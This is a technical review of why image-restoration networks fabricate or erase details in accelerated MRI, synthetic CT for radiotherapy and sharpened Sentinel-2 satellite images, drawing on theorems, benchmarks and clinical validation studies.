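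A network can avoid the transfer if the two images produce slightly different readings and it learns to distinguish them, but it then becomes sensitive to noise. Suppose two images differ by 150, their readings differ by 1, and a network restores both to within 1. Gottschling and colleagues derive a bound which implies that this network must magnify some change in its input by a factor of at least (150 − 2)/1 = 148, so noise of size 1 can replace one image with the other. They also trained a network three times on the same images, with no noise, a little noise and a lot of noise in the measurements. The version trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the version trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable.

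Some of their other results have headlines that are stronger than the proofs support. One headline is that hallucinations are not rare events. The theorem shows that their probability is above zero, but not by how much. It establishes a high probability only for noise whose average is chosen to push the measurement of one image towards that of another. Neither version gives an estimate of how often a hospital scanner would produce a false lesion.

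Another theorem shows that any finite set of images on which a network does well can be extended to infinitely many larger sets on which it mostly hallucinates. The finite set can include both training and test images, so good test scores alone cannot rule out the problem. But the proof builds each larger set by adding altered copies of a training image, chosen to defeat that network, and it doesn't show that real brain scans form such a set. The theorem also shows that an algorithm, given a description of the larger set, can construct networks that restore every image in it. This is possible because the altered copies leave a faint trace in the measurements and the proof assumes no noise. Knowing which images are possible can therefore make up for weak measurements. Sparse regularisation usually avoids detail transfer for a similar reason. If the true images are nearly sparse and the measurements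 suit them, two very different images of that kind cannot have almost the same measurements.

Ordinary training may not find the best method even where one exists. For the two blocks, an answer of 175 at the bright pixel gives the smallest worst-case error, but no training example has 175 as its target. Gottschling and colleagues prove that achieving a small error on such examples can rule out achieving the smallest possible worst-case error.

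### When a false detail is unavoidable

Iagaru and colleagues turned these results into conditions that a program can check. Their theory also covers sensors with a nonlinear response and methods that return several images for one measurement, as diffusion models can. Most of the theory concerns methods with two desirable properties, consistency and realism. A method is consistent if its images reproduce the measurement, to within the noise, when passed back through a model of the sensor. It is realistic if every image it returns is realistic.

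A consistent method can transfer a detail from one image to another only if the detail changes the measurement by no more than twice the noise level. Within that range, the method adds the false detail to an image if and only if it is too accurate on the image that really has the detail. It is too accurate if its error on that image stays below a threshold of at most half the detail's size for all the noise under consideration, and if it reproduces the image exactly in at least one case. An engineer can test this without knowing the truth about a particular patient, using a simulated scan and two plausible images that give nearly the same measurement, one with the detail and one without.

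The theory also limits how large a false detail can be. The true image and the output of a consistent, realistic method both belong to the feasible set, so they cannot differ by more than its diameter. Across all measurements, the difference cannot exceed the kernel size. A small feasible set would therefore make the output of any such method more reliable, whichever network produced it.

Below half the diameter, false details become inevitable for two kinds of realistic method. One kind is so stable that noise hardly changes its output. The other is consistent and also concentrated, which means the images it returns for one measurement are all close together. If those images all lie within η of one another and the feasible set is more than 2η wide, some possible truth lies further than η from what the method returned. A consistent method that returns a single image is always concentrated.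 Iagaru and colleagues point out that training with added noise does not help, because it makes a network more stable.

The theorem applies to methods that return one convincing answer, which is what most users want, so "inevitable" has exceptions. A diffusion model that runs many times and returns the bright pixel in only some images is not concentrated, and a reader who sees the whole set can tell that the pixel is in doubt. The compromise image, with 15 pixels at 95 and one at 175, is also an exception. It is consistent because it averages 100, but it isn't realistic because it matches neither scene.

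### Estimating the limit from a collection of images

The algorithm of Iagaru and colleagues estimates a feasible set from a collection of full-quality images. It simulates the measurement of each image, then gathers the images whose simulated measurements match a new measurement to within the noise. The estimated diameter is the distance between the two gathered images that are furthest apart, and a person can inspect this pair to see what the measurement left undetermined. If no image in the collection matches, the algorithm gives no estimate.

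The estimate can only be too small, because no collection holds every realistic image. Iagaru and colleagues proved that it converges to the true diameter as the collection grows, provided the sampling can reach every part of the set of realistic images. Half the estimate is therefore a valid lower bound on the worst-case error, but a false detail could be larger than the full estimate.

They first tested the theory on handwritten digits from MNIST, reduced from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12. They trained the same network at three noise levels and withheld every 1, 3 and 4 from training. The null space has at least 640 dimensions, yet without noise the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including the digits it had never seen. No two digits in the collection had the same reduced version, so the kernel size was zero. As the noise rose, more digits fitted each reduced image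 and the network made more errors, such as producing a 9 in place of a 4. Having fewer measurements than pixels therefore leads to fabricated features only when more than one realistic image fits the same measurements.

#### Brain MRI

For MRI, the team used more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection, and simulated eightfold acceleration. The network was a U-Net, a common design for image restoration. The automatic search failed here because the U-Net could distinguish even the scans with the closest measurements. The team therefore made its own pairs by copying a detail from one scan, keeping only its null-space part and blending that into another scan. If the altered scan still looks realistic, the measurements cannot distinguish it from the original.

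Added blood vessels and a pineal cyst passed this test, and neither appeared in the U-Net's reconstruction. If the patient had really had the cyst, the network would have removed it. A mass from another scan failed the test because much of it registered in the measurements. Its null-space part therefore no longer resembled the original, and a method consistent with the measurements could not have invented that mass.

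For a larger test, they replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 pairs after discarding those with poorly matched measurements or unsuitable reconstructions. The floor on the worst error for each pair is half the distance between its two images. The U-Net's worst error was rarely that low, though of the same order of magnitude, and its output usually matched neither image. Another network might therefore have had a lower worst error on these pairs. The room for improvement may be smaller than this gap suggests, because each estimated feasible set held only two images and a fuller set could have a higher floor.

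Repeating a scan might not expose such an error. In one example, the team treated an altered scan as the truth and added fresh noise to the measurements. Within the region that mattered, all 11 reconstructions they kept were at least 90 times closer to the original wrong output than to the assumed truth.

#### Sentinel-2 images

The satellite test used a diffusion model that sharpens Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. The 179 image pairs were too few to find matches between whole images, so Iagaru and colleagues cut the images into patches 40 metres across. That gave more than 160,000 data points and many patches with the same coarse version. Some of the alternative sharp versions were odd, such as farmland in the middle of a forest, but they were consistent with the coarse data.

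In a random sample of 1,000 patches, the model's worst-case error was already as low as any network could achieve. This is much stronger evidence than the MRI test that missing measurements set the limit. The model predicted values near the middle of each feasible set, which also limited the sharp detail in its output. Pasting details gave mixed results. The coarse image could not show whether certain buildings were in good condition, so any definite answer would have been a guess. But an attempt to delete a group of houses left an unrealistic blur, because the houses did register in the coarse image. A method consistent with that image would have kept something like them.

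#### What the estimates assume

These calculations need a good model of the sensor and a limit on the noise, which Iagaru and colleagues did not have for MRI. The pasting method works only for linear sensors. The result also depends on the measure of distance. The team measured distance only inside chosen regions so that small details would count, but the convergence proof does not cover measures that ignore the rest of the image. People judged by eye whether outputs were realistic, since no general method guarantees that an image belongs to the realistic set.

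For medicine, the most important assumption is that the collection includes the abnormalities a doctor needs to detect. If it contains no example of a rare tumour, the algorithm will find no pair that differs by that tumour, and the estimated diameter will be too small in a case where the doctor needs the warning. Bhadra and colleagues note that even a large training set may lack new abnormalities.

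### Realistic appearance against accuracy

The compromise value of 175 has the smallest worst-case error but looks like neither scene. Blau and Michaeli studied this conflict in general in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017). They measure realism by the standard of distribution matching, and distortion by the average error against the true image. For each permitted departure from realism, P, one can ask for the lowest distortion that any method could reach:

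D(P) = smallest average distortion, given distance(outputs, real images) ≤ P

Requiring more realism means a smaller P, which can never lower D. If the distance is convex in the distribution of outputs, D(P) is convex too, as *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics* (2024) sets out. The last steps towards perfect realism then reduce accuracy at least as much as earlier steps of the same size. In *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, Blau and Michaeli (2019) extended the trade-off to compressed images by adding a limit on file size.

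The tradeoff curve between accuracy and realism depends on the sensor as well as the images. If the measurement determined the scene completely, a perfect restoration would be both accurate and realistic. The tradeoff is therefore another consequence of missing measurements.

Suppose the two blocks are equally common. A method that always answers 175 at the doubtful pixel has a squared error of 75², or 5,625, every time. A realistic method has to draw the bright pixel in half its outputs without knowing when that is correct. It is exactly right half the time and off by 150 otherwise, so its average squared error is 11,250, twice as much. Both methods, however, have an average absolute error of 75. How much realism increases the error therefore depends on the error measure, and neither measure reflects that 175 looks like a compromise while the wrong sharp answers look correct. Iagaru and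 colleagues take the trade-off to suggest that pursuing realistic images inherently increases the risk of hallucination.

### What the choice of loss can still change

Even if missing measurements set a floor, how engineers train a network still matters, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that, of 1,000 blocks with a reading of 100, 900 are uniform and 100 have the bright pixel, always in the same place, and that nothing nearby indicates which blocks have it. The table compares three idealised networks.

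| Training goal | Blocks drawn with a bright pixel | Fabricated | Removed | Average error at that pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 error alone | 0 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Distribution matching, bright pixel in 10% of target images | 100 | 90 | 90 | 27 |
| Distribution matching, bright pixel in 50% of target images | 500 | 450 | 50 | 75 |

The L1 network always draws the more common value, because that minimises the average absolute error. The other two draw the bright pixel as often as their target collections show it, but in randomly chosen blocks. The sensor is the same in every row, and no network that must choose between the two scenes can get fewer than 100 blocks wrong. Training determines how far a network exceeds that minimum and whether its errors are fabricated or removed features. The L1 network makes the fewest errors in total, but a doctor looking for rare bright lesions would never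 see one in its images. The last row is worst because its target collection has the wrong mix, which can be fixed without better measurements.

In the tumour experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the source scans showed the tumours that CycleGAN erased, so missing measurements cannot explain the loss. The L1 network, given the same scans, had the least bias. One kind of MRI does not determine every detail of another, so some translation error is unavoidable, but the loss of those tumours went well beyond that. The argument from missing measurements is much stronger for super-resolution and accelerated scans, where the data may contain no usable trace of the missing detail.

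Iagaru and colleagues conclude that once a network has reached the lowest error possible for a problem, the problem has to change. Engineers can narrow the set of images they treat as possible, which takes little effort but fails for a patient whose disease they left out. They can also take more measurements or reduce the noise. Adding equally precise measurements to an MRI scan while keeping all the existing ones can shrink but not enlarge the set of possible images, though the examination takes longer.

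## The case for use within a tested task

Granstedt and colleagues distinguish hallucinations that degrade performance on a task from those that have no significant effect on it. People who hold the third view start from that distinction. They accept that a generated image will contain errors, some of them unavoidable because measurements are missing, and judge the image by whether those errors change the outcome of a stated task. They can therefore accept an image with visibly wrong pixels or reject one that looks flawless.

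The main medical example is synthetic CT, a CT-like image that software generates from another scan, usually an MRI. Doctors use it to plan radiotherapy. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*, a 2026 review, reports that synthetic CT is now used routinely at multiple institutions, including for prostate treatment planned from MRI alone.

### Why radiotherapy planning needs a CT

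Before radiotherapy, a program calculates how much radiation each part of the body will absorb. The calculation depends on how strongly the tissue along each beam weakens the radiation, which in turn depends on the tissue's electron density. A CT scan provides this information in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1000, water is 0 and dense bone is well above 0. MRI shows soft tissue more clearly, so many patients have both scans, which staff then align. *Application of synthetic computed tomography based on a deep learning model* (2026) puts the uncertainty in that alignment at up to 5 millimetres, so the conventional method also has errors. Planning from MRI alone avoids both the alignment and the CT scan.

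The MRI signal reflects the density of protons and their magnetic behaviour, neither of which directly gives electron density. Bone and air are the hardest to tell apart. Singhrao, Dugan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating the Hounsfield unit assignment and dose differences* that both produce little MRI signal, although they lie far apart on the CT scale. A network has to infer which is which from the surrounding anatomy.

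### Why dose calculation tolerates errors that diagnosis does not

Cohen and colleagues warned doctors against diagnosing from translated images, but radiotherapy planning doesn't require this. The doctor already knows about the tumour and can outline it on the MRI, so the outline stays in place even if the tumour is missing from the synthetic CT.

Small image errors also have little effect on radiation dose. A typical photon beam loses roughly 4% of its strength per centimetre of soft tissue. Suppose a network erases a lesion 1 centimetre across that differs from its surroundings by 50 HU, or about 5% in density. A radiologist looking for the lesion in that image would miss it, but for a beam passing through the lesion, the error is equivalent to half a millimetre of tissue and changes the beam's strength by about 0.2%. If nine equal beams meet at the target and only one passes through the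 lesion, the total dose there changes by about 0.02%.

Small errors in opposite directions also tend to cancel along a beam's path, but large errors over a long stretch don't. If the network fills a 2-centimetre air cavity with soft tissue, the program will calculate that the beam arrives about 8% weaker than it really does. The same mistake matters more with protons, because they deposit most of their energy just before they stop, and their calculated stopping point would be about 2 centimetres from the true one.

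### How validation works

Van Elmpt, Taasti and Redalen (2023) note in *Current and future developments of synthetic computed tomography generation for radiotherapy* that early papers in the field mainly reported how accurate the HU values were, while recent ones evaluate the whole treatment process. Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues (2026) report a clear example of the newer approach, the open competition SynthRAD2025, in *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy*. The competition used scans from 2,362 patients at five European centres. Some teams generated CT from MRI, and others from cone-beam CT, the lower-quality scan that a treatment machine takes to position the patient.

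The organisers compared each synthetic CT with a real CT of the same patient. They calculated Hounsfield-unit error as the average absolute difference between the two inside the body. To check anatomy, they had the same program outline organs and bones in both images and measured the overlap. To check the dose, they designed a treatment plan on the real CT, then recalculated the dose on the synthetic one with the beams unchanged. They compared the two results in the high-dose region and on summary figures such as the dose that at least 98% of the target receives and the average dose to nearby organs.

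Another dose measure is the gamma pass rate. A direct point-by-point comparison would penalise a tiny sideways shift wherever the dose changes steeply. Gamma therefore allows for a small difference in position as well as in dose. For each point in the synthetic dose map, it is

γ = smallest value of √[(distance / 2 mm)² + (dose difference / 2%)²]

over all points in the real dose map, and a point passes if γ is at most 1. A point whose dose is 3% too high fails if the comparison allows no movement, since 3/2 is 1.5. If the real map has exactly that dose 1 millimetre away, γ falls to 0.5 and the point passes. The pass rate is the share of points that pass, among those that receive at least a tenth of the prescribed dose.

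The organisers also scored a crude baseline that treated every patient as a body-shaped volume of water. The table compares it with the first- and last-ranked networks for MRI.

| Image used to calculate dose | HU error | Photon gamma pass rate | Proton gamma pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-ranked network | 65 | 98.3% | 84.0% |
| Last-ranked network | 146 | 82.5% | 55.2% |
| Uniform water | 309 | 78.1% | 59.6% |

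A patient modelled as uniform water, with no bones or lungs, still passes at 78% of points for photon dose. Photon dose is therefore very tolerant of image errors, and a pass rate in the low eighties is poor. The last-ranked network had less than half the HU error of uniform water but did worse than water on proton dose. Across the MRI entries, Rogowski and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, about −0.5, between HU error and the gamma pass rate for either photons or protons. The correlation was stronger for cone-beam CT, where the best entry reached pass rates of 99.3% for photons and 88.6% for protons.

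Some patients must have scored well below the winner's mean photon pass rate of 98.3%, because the standard deviation was 5.4 percentage points and no patient can score above 100%. The proton figures may be somewhat pessimistic, because the plans did not include the usual allowance for small range errors and the real CT never lined up perfectly with the MRI. All the ranked teams trained on matched pairs, so their results are weak evidence about unpaired methods such as CycleGAN.

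In *Standardizing MRI-only radiotherapy commissioning* (2026), Cusumano, Maspero and colleagues tested four products already licensed for clinical use. They generated three or four synthetic CTs for each of 32 patients from two centres and recalculated photon plans on them. A plan was acceptable if the summary dose figures differed by less than 2% and the gamma pass rate reached 95%. By this standard, 37 of 43 pelvic plans and 30 of 39 brain plans were acceptable. The products usually worked, but about one in seven pelvic plans and nearly one in four brain plans failed.

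The team used the acceptable plans to set tolerance values for hospitals to compare their own results with. The mandatory limits run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those plans, according to the version in the 2026 conference abstracts of ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society. The checks include a separate HU error for bone, which a whole-body average could hide. Hospitals needed a common standard, because *Challenges and opportunities in the development and clinical implementation* (2024), a position paper from an expert workshop, found no consensus on how to commission synthetic CT or control its quality.

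### Where synthetic CT fails

*Synthetic CT artifacts in MR‐only brain radiotherapy* (Lee, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital's attempt to introduce MRI-only planning. The team generated synthetic CTs for 25 brain patients who also had real CTs, and found wrong HU values at the borders of tissue, bone and air in 16 of them. In some, the software had filled air cavities near the sinuses with bone, and in others it had made the skull look less dense than it was. In the examples shown, the treatment would have covered less of the target than planned. In two of the five patients who had had surgery, the software showed bone next to a surgical mesh as air and the mesh as bone.

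In one failure, a badly placed receiver coil led to a synthetic CT that showed parts of the skin and skull as air, even though the MRI looked clinically acceptable. Someone who checked only the MRI would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The hospital's software classified tissue by comparing MRI signals with an atlas of normal anatomy. It did not use deep learning, so its error rates may not apply to newer networks. Lee and colleagues expect many of the same problems to persist, because these problems come from the patient's anatomy or the way staff take the scan. The vendor has since introduced a version that uses a conditional GAN and a single MRI sequence, which should at least be less sensitive to movement between sequences.

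Zala, Lapaeva and colleagues (2026) tested a GAN on patients with hip implants in *Widening MR-only radiotherapy to patients with hip implants*. Metal destroys the MRI signal around it, and 10 to 20% of the patients at their Zurich centre have a replaced hip. A network trained only on patients without implants put air where the metal should have been. After training on patients with implants, the network usually drew the metal in the right place. The best-performing version still had an average error of 280 HU near the implants, against 49 HU elsewhere, yet 98.4% of points in the high-dose region passed a stricter gamma test of 1% and 1 millimetre. This result supports the argument from fitness for purpose, although the study had only 20 patients.

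Large pockets of air in the rectum caused the remaining failures. Every dose error above 2% came from two patients who had them, and none of the other training cases did. In both patients, the network also drew metal outside the implant region more often. Zala and colleagues recommend preparing patients in a standard way to reduce the air, and keeping strictly to the product's intended use where a training set cannot include implants.

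Dose errors can also stay local. *Dental metal artifacts in magnetic resonance-based synthetic computed tomography for brain radiotherapy* (2026) reports median dose differences within 0.3%, except right next to the metal. Such artifacts may not matter for a brain tumour far from the teeth, but could matter a good deal for a tumour in the mouth.

Synthetic CTs can be accurate on average but wrong for an unusual patient, so some hospitals also check each image before treatment. In *Patient-specific quality assurance strategies for synthetic computed tomography in magnetic resonance-only radiotherapy*, Dal Bello, Lapaeva and colleagues (2023) generated a second synthetic CT with a separate network and compared the doses. The check took less than 10 minutes, and the doses agreed within 2%. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a real CT, because two networks trained without examples of implants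 could make the same mistake. In *Cone beam CT for QA of synthetic CT in MRI only*, Palmér, Persson and colleagues (2018) recalculated the plan on a real scan, the cone-beam CT that patients already have at the treatment machine. *Clinical implementation of patient-specific quality assurance for synthetic computed tomography* (Nella, Tanadini-Lang and Dal Bello, 2025) describes an automated check in routine use. It catches large outliers, and a patient whose image fails then gets an ordinary planning CT.

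### Recoverable detail in Sentinel-2 images

Mapping has no equally settled procedure, but some researchers make a similar case for modest sharpening. Nguyen, Anger and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Alias and Band-Shift for Sentinel-2 Super-Resolution*, argue that Sentinel-2 records more fine detail than its 10-metre pixels suggest. Its optics blur the scene only slightly relative to the pixel spacing, so fine patterns are recorded as false coarser ones (aliasing). The satellite also records its colour bands at slightly different moments, which shifts them relative to one another.

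A row of four fine pixels, a, b, c and d, shows why a shift helps. In this example, one pixel has brightness 100, the others have brightness 0, and the pattern is the same in red and green light. The red band averages a with b, and c with d. The green band, shifted by one fine pixel, averages b with c. If a is the bright pixel, the red values are 50 and 0, and the green value is 0. If b is the bright pixel, the red values are the same but the green value is 50. Adding the shifted green band therefore makes it possible to distinguish two scenes that look identical in red. The shift makes the null space smaller, provided that the object looks similar in both colours.

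To test this, Nguyen and colleagues simulated six sensors, with and without aliasing and with different shifts, and trained a network on each. They scored the networks by PSNR, which measures pixel error in decibels, with higher scores meaning less error. The score was 46.69 with neither effect, 46.67 with aliasing alone, 49.30 with aliasing and a fixed shift, and 48.12 with aliasing and a random shift, which was the simulation closest to the real satellite. On real images, networks given only one colour band each scored 0.88 decibels lower than a network given all three. Both results support the claim that the bands together carry recoverable detail.

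The team then trained networks on same-day pictures from Planet's satellites to double the resolution of real images, from 10 metres to 5. A network trained with L1 loss alone scored 42.21 decibels. The same network with ESRGAN's adversarial and perceptual losses added scored 37.29, or about three times the squared error. The L1 images looked slightly smoother but showed similar detail, without colour artifacts.

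Nguyen and colleagues call the L1 results free of hallucinated details in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they say only that one can be confident there are few. The milder wording fits the evidence better, because they did not count fabricated features, and a network trained on pixel error will naturally do well on a pixel-error score. Although they expect the network to blur ambiguous places rather than guess, it can still draw a sharp false detail or leave out a real one, because L1 loss favours the more common candidate, as with the bright pixel.

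### Testing sharpened images on mapping tasks

*Beyond Pretty Pictures* describes Sen4x, a network that sharpens Sentinel-2 images from a resolution of 10 metres to 2.5. It combines patterns learned from finer images with eight slightly offset passes over the same place, which supply more measurements than a single pass. The developers tested it on land-cover maps of Hanoi, Vietnam, with seven classes such as buildings, water and cropland. They trained a classifier on real high-resolution images, then ran it on sharpened images of an area held back from training.

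The main score was mean intersection over union, which divides the area where the map and the correct labels agree on a class by the area that either assigns to that class, then averages over the classes. Real high-resolution images scored 66.3%, Sen4x images 51.6%, and Sentinel-2 images enlarged by simple interpolation 27.8%. Sen4x therefore closed a little over 60% of the gap between the interpolated and real high-resolution images. Part of that gain may come from Sen4x images looking more like the classifier's training data, which contained only sharp images. A classifier trained on the coarse images would have been a stronger baseline.

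Image scores were a poor guide to map quality. Of the trained models, HighResNet, an older network that also merges several passes, had the best PSNR and the lowest hallucination score but produced the worst maps, at 38.7%. The blur in its images limited false detail but also removed the edges the classifier needed. A model with a high overall score can also do poorly on one class. The classifier recognised 34% of grassland in Sen4x images, compared with 58% in real images and 76% in interpolated ones. The figure for interpolated images may be so high because the classifier labelled too much land as grassland.

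Li, Chai and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, GeoSR-Bench, in *Beyond Visual Fidelity*. They gathered images from about 36,000 locations and set two sharpening problems. The first is to sharpen 500-metre pixels from MODIS, a satellite instrument, to the 30-metre pixels of the Landsat-8 satellite. The second is to sharpen Sentinel-2's 10-metre pixels to the 0.6-metre pixels of US aerial photographs. They tested nine sharpening models on each problem with five mapping tasks and three task networks, for 270 combinations across the two problems. They also retrained the task networks on each model's output, so the networks' unfamiliarity with sharpened images cannot explain a poor result.

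The table shows the seven pixel-labelling tasks. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a network misses real features or marks false ones. Each entry is the best score any combination achieved with that kind of image.

| Task | Coarse images | Sharpened images | Real fine images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Roads | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Land cover, Vermont | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
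| Land cover, Chesapeake Bay | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Rivers | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Urban land cover | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Crop types | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Sharpening added little over running the best available task network on the coarse images. Li and colleagues report larger gains because they compare results within each task network. With one network, sharpening raised the building score from 0.12 to 0.46, but another network scored 0.50 on the coarse images without sharpening. The benchmark is also demanding, because each Sentinel-2 pixel has to become about 278 fine ones, compared with 16 for Sen4x and four for Nguyen and colleagues.

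Estimates of continuous quantities came out better. Sharpening MODIS images cut the error in tree height by about a quarter and the error in plant productivity by about a third. For both, the best sharpened images gave more accurate estimates than real Landsat images. Li and colleagues suggest that the sharpened images may contain less sensor noise. If so, a sharpened image can be more useful for a task than a real one, even if it is less faithful to the scene.

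They also compared each model's image scores with its task results. Among the three best models for a task, the correlation was often low or negative, especially for Sentinel-2. It generally became positive when they included all nine models, because the very poor ones did badly on both measures. Image scores can identify a bad model but are little help in choosing between good ones. On the Vermont task, a GAN called SeD had the second-lowest structural similarity score of the nine but gave the best land-cover map with all three task networks.

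Sharpening was also tested for detecting individual dead trees with crowns 5 to 10 metres across, smaller than a Sentinel-2 pixel. Detection from the coarse images was close to zero, and sharpening improved it by 4% at most. The sharpened images had ordinary PSNR values, so those values did not show that the trees' locations could not be recovered.

### Features and uses outside the test

The main objection to the third view is that a task test covers only the task. In the dose example, the image with the erased lesion would pass every dose check, and one invented house would barely change a land-cover score. A successful test also doesn't stop someone from using the image for something else. Supporters can answer that nobody should read the image for anything it wasn't tested on, and that the original scan remains available. This is a fairly good answer in MRI-only radiotherapy, where the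 synthetic CT is used mainly to calculate the dose and the doctor still has the MRI.

Even there, staff also use the synthetic CT to position the patient, by comparing it with the cone-beam scan at the treatment machine. Cusumano and colleagues tested this use separately. Positions based on the synthetic CT were within 1 millimetre and 1 degree of those based on the real CT in 89% of brain comparisons but only 74% of pelvic ones, although more of the pelvic plans had passed on dose. A hospital that had tested only the dose would not have known that positions matched less often for pelvic patients.

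Maps show the same problem. SeD gave the best road maps in GeoSR-Bench, but when Li and colleagues used its images to estimate tree height in California, their lowest error was higher than with the unsharpened images. A municipality that chose SeD to map its roads would have done better to use the original images to estimate tree height.

The patients with rectal air show that a network can fail on some patients even within its stated task. Their images had the same purpose as everyone else's, but the training data included too few people like them. A test therefore has to specify the patients or places it covers as well as the use, and someone has to notice when a new case falls outside those limits. Radiotherapy departments can check each patient and fall back on a real CT.

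Sharpened satellite images are seldom used in such a controlled setting. According to *Beyond Pretty Pictures*, one practical advantage of enhanced images is that the same image can serve several tasks, including interpretation by eye. That also makes it hard to limit the image to tested uses. In Hanoi, the classifier missed about three in ten building pixels in the Sen4x images. Maps with that many omissions may be good enough for estimating how built-up a district is, but not for deciding whether a particular house was there.

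## Fabricated and removed features in medical images

A doctor who plans radiotherapy with a synthetic CT still has the original MRI, but a doctor making a diagnosis reads the network's output itself. Accelerated MRI is the most common case, because scanner makers already sell networks that build images from shortened scans. Tests on real patients' data have shown false anatomy in some of these images, but it is much less clear how often this happens or whether it misleads anyone.

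### False anatomy in the 2020 fastMRI challenge

Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, describe a competition that Facebook AI Research and New York University organised. An MRI scanner takes measurements at a fixed rate, so a shorter scan has fewer. The organisers gathered 7,299 complete brain scans and held back 894 for the final test. They deleted measurements from these to imitate faster scans and gave the teams the remaining measurements. One track imitated fourfold acceleration and another eightfold. The third, the Transfer track, used fourfold scans from GE and Philips machines, although the teams could train only on scans from Siemens machines.

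Eight groups submitted 19 entries. The organisers ranked them by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure with the complete scan and equals 1 for a perfect copy. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience then reviewed the top three entries in each track. A neuroradiologist had picked six cases per track, including tumours, strokes and the after-effects of surgery. The six radiologists ranked the three versions of each case by how well they showed the disease, with the complete scan for reference and without knowing which team had made which image.

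False structures appeared in all three tracks. A fourfold-accelerated image from the team Neurospin showed a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. An eightfold-accelerated image from ATB showed a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and blurred the edge of a real tumour-like mass. In the Transfer track, ResoNNance's network added a false feature that resembled a groove in the brain surface, or perhaps a prominent vessel. The table gives the average scores. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). An artifact score of 1 means no artifacts, and a 3 means artifacts that would affect diagnosis.

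| Track | Team | SSIM | Mean rank | Artifact score | False structure in the published examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 | 1.53 | |
| Fourfold | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 | 1.81 | Vessels |
| Fourfold | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 | 1.75 | Vessels |
| Eightfold | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 | 1.67 | |
| Eightfold | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 | 1.86 | |
| Eightfold | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 | 1.92 | Fluid-filled cleft |
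| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 | 1.42 | |
| Transfer | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 | 1.61 | |
| Transfer | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 | 3.08 | Groove or vessel |

Neurospin came second in the fourfold track despite its false vessels. Its average artifact score was well inside the acceptable range, because a serious error in one case only slightly changes an average over six. SSIM was reliable for identifying the best team, since the image with the highest SSIM also got the best rating from the radiologists in 16 of the 18 cases. But the images with false structures also had high SSIM, so a score that is good for ranking networks can still fail to detect the errors that matter most to a patient.

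The radiologists were unhappier with the eightfold images than the artifact scores suggest. Several said that none of the eightfold or Transfer images would be acceptable in a clinic. At fourfold acceleration, some had trouble seeing any real difference between the top three. The radiologists' rankings agreed only moderately in both Siemens tracks, with a coefficient of 0.46 at fourfold and 0.39 at eightfold, where 1 is complete agreement. The coefficient was 0.78 in the Transfer track, where ResoNNance's faults were plain.

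All five finalist teams trained their networks on SSIM or on a closely related score combined with L1 error, and none of the published descriptions includes a discriminator. Distribution matching therefore can't explain the false vessels. Missing measurements, together with unusual inputs such as the signal around metal staples, are a more likely cause. Synthetic CT networks also failed near metal, so several kinds of network may be less reliable for patients who have had surgery.

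Some errors both removed a real feature and fabricated a false one. Muckley and colleagues describe models that turned an abnormality into a normal-looking groove or vessel, which a radiologist would have no reason to question.

The challenge doesn't show how often fabrication occurs, because the radiologists saw only 18 of the 894 cases, and the neuroradiologist had chosen those for their disease and difficulty. It also doesn't show whether the false structures would have fooled anyone, because the readers had the true image in front of them. The organisers simulated faster scans by removing measurements from completed ones, which may not reproduce everything that happens in a real faster scan. Muckley and colleagues recommend repeating the tests on real faster scans before clinical use. Nobody used the entries for patient care, so they could not have harmed any patients.

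### New artifacts from a product in clinical use

Deep Resolve Boost, from Siemens Healthineers, is a commercial network that reconstructs accelerated MRI scans. Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared it with standard brain scans in *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*, and Iagaru and colleagues quote their main results. An MRI examination usually has several sequences, each a series of images taken with one setting. The accelerated images were of good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases, and their quality matched or exceeded that of the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. But artifacts absent from the standard scan appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, and existing artifacts became more pronounced in 27.3%.

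If the 95.7% and the 84.8% refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80.5% of the sequences had equal or better quality but also a new artifact. An overall grade depends on noise and sharpness across the whole picture, while an artifact may occupy a few millimetres. The new artifacts were commonly in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. The accelerated images also showed the boundaries of the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly. A reader could easily give a good grade to an image with a fault in one of these small regions.

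In two of the patients, the accelerated FLAIR images looked slightly better than the standard ones and had less noise, but the artifacts appeared as new bright areas in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed 3D images, showed no lesion there. A radiologist would have needed to check those sequences to have good grounds for dismissing the bright areas.

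#### Why less noise can mean more visible artifacts

Guidance from Siemens Healthineers helps explain why images can look clean but contain new artifacts. If a scanner takes 1/R of the usual measurements, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to at most 1/√R of its original value, which is 71% at twofold acceleration, 58% at threefold and 50% at fourfold. In a conventional image, the extra noise gathers in visible clouds, so the radiologist can see which regions are unreliable. Deep Resolve removes the clouds, so those regions are no longer obvious, and detail in them may be blurred.

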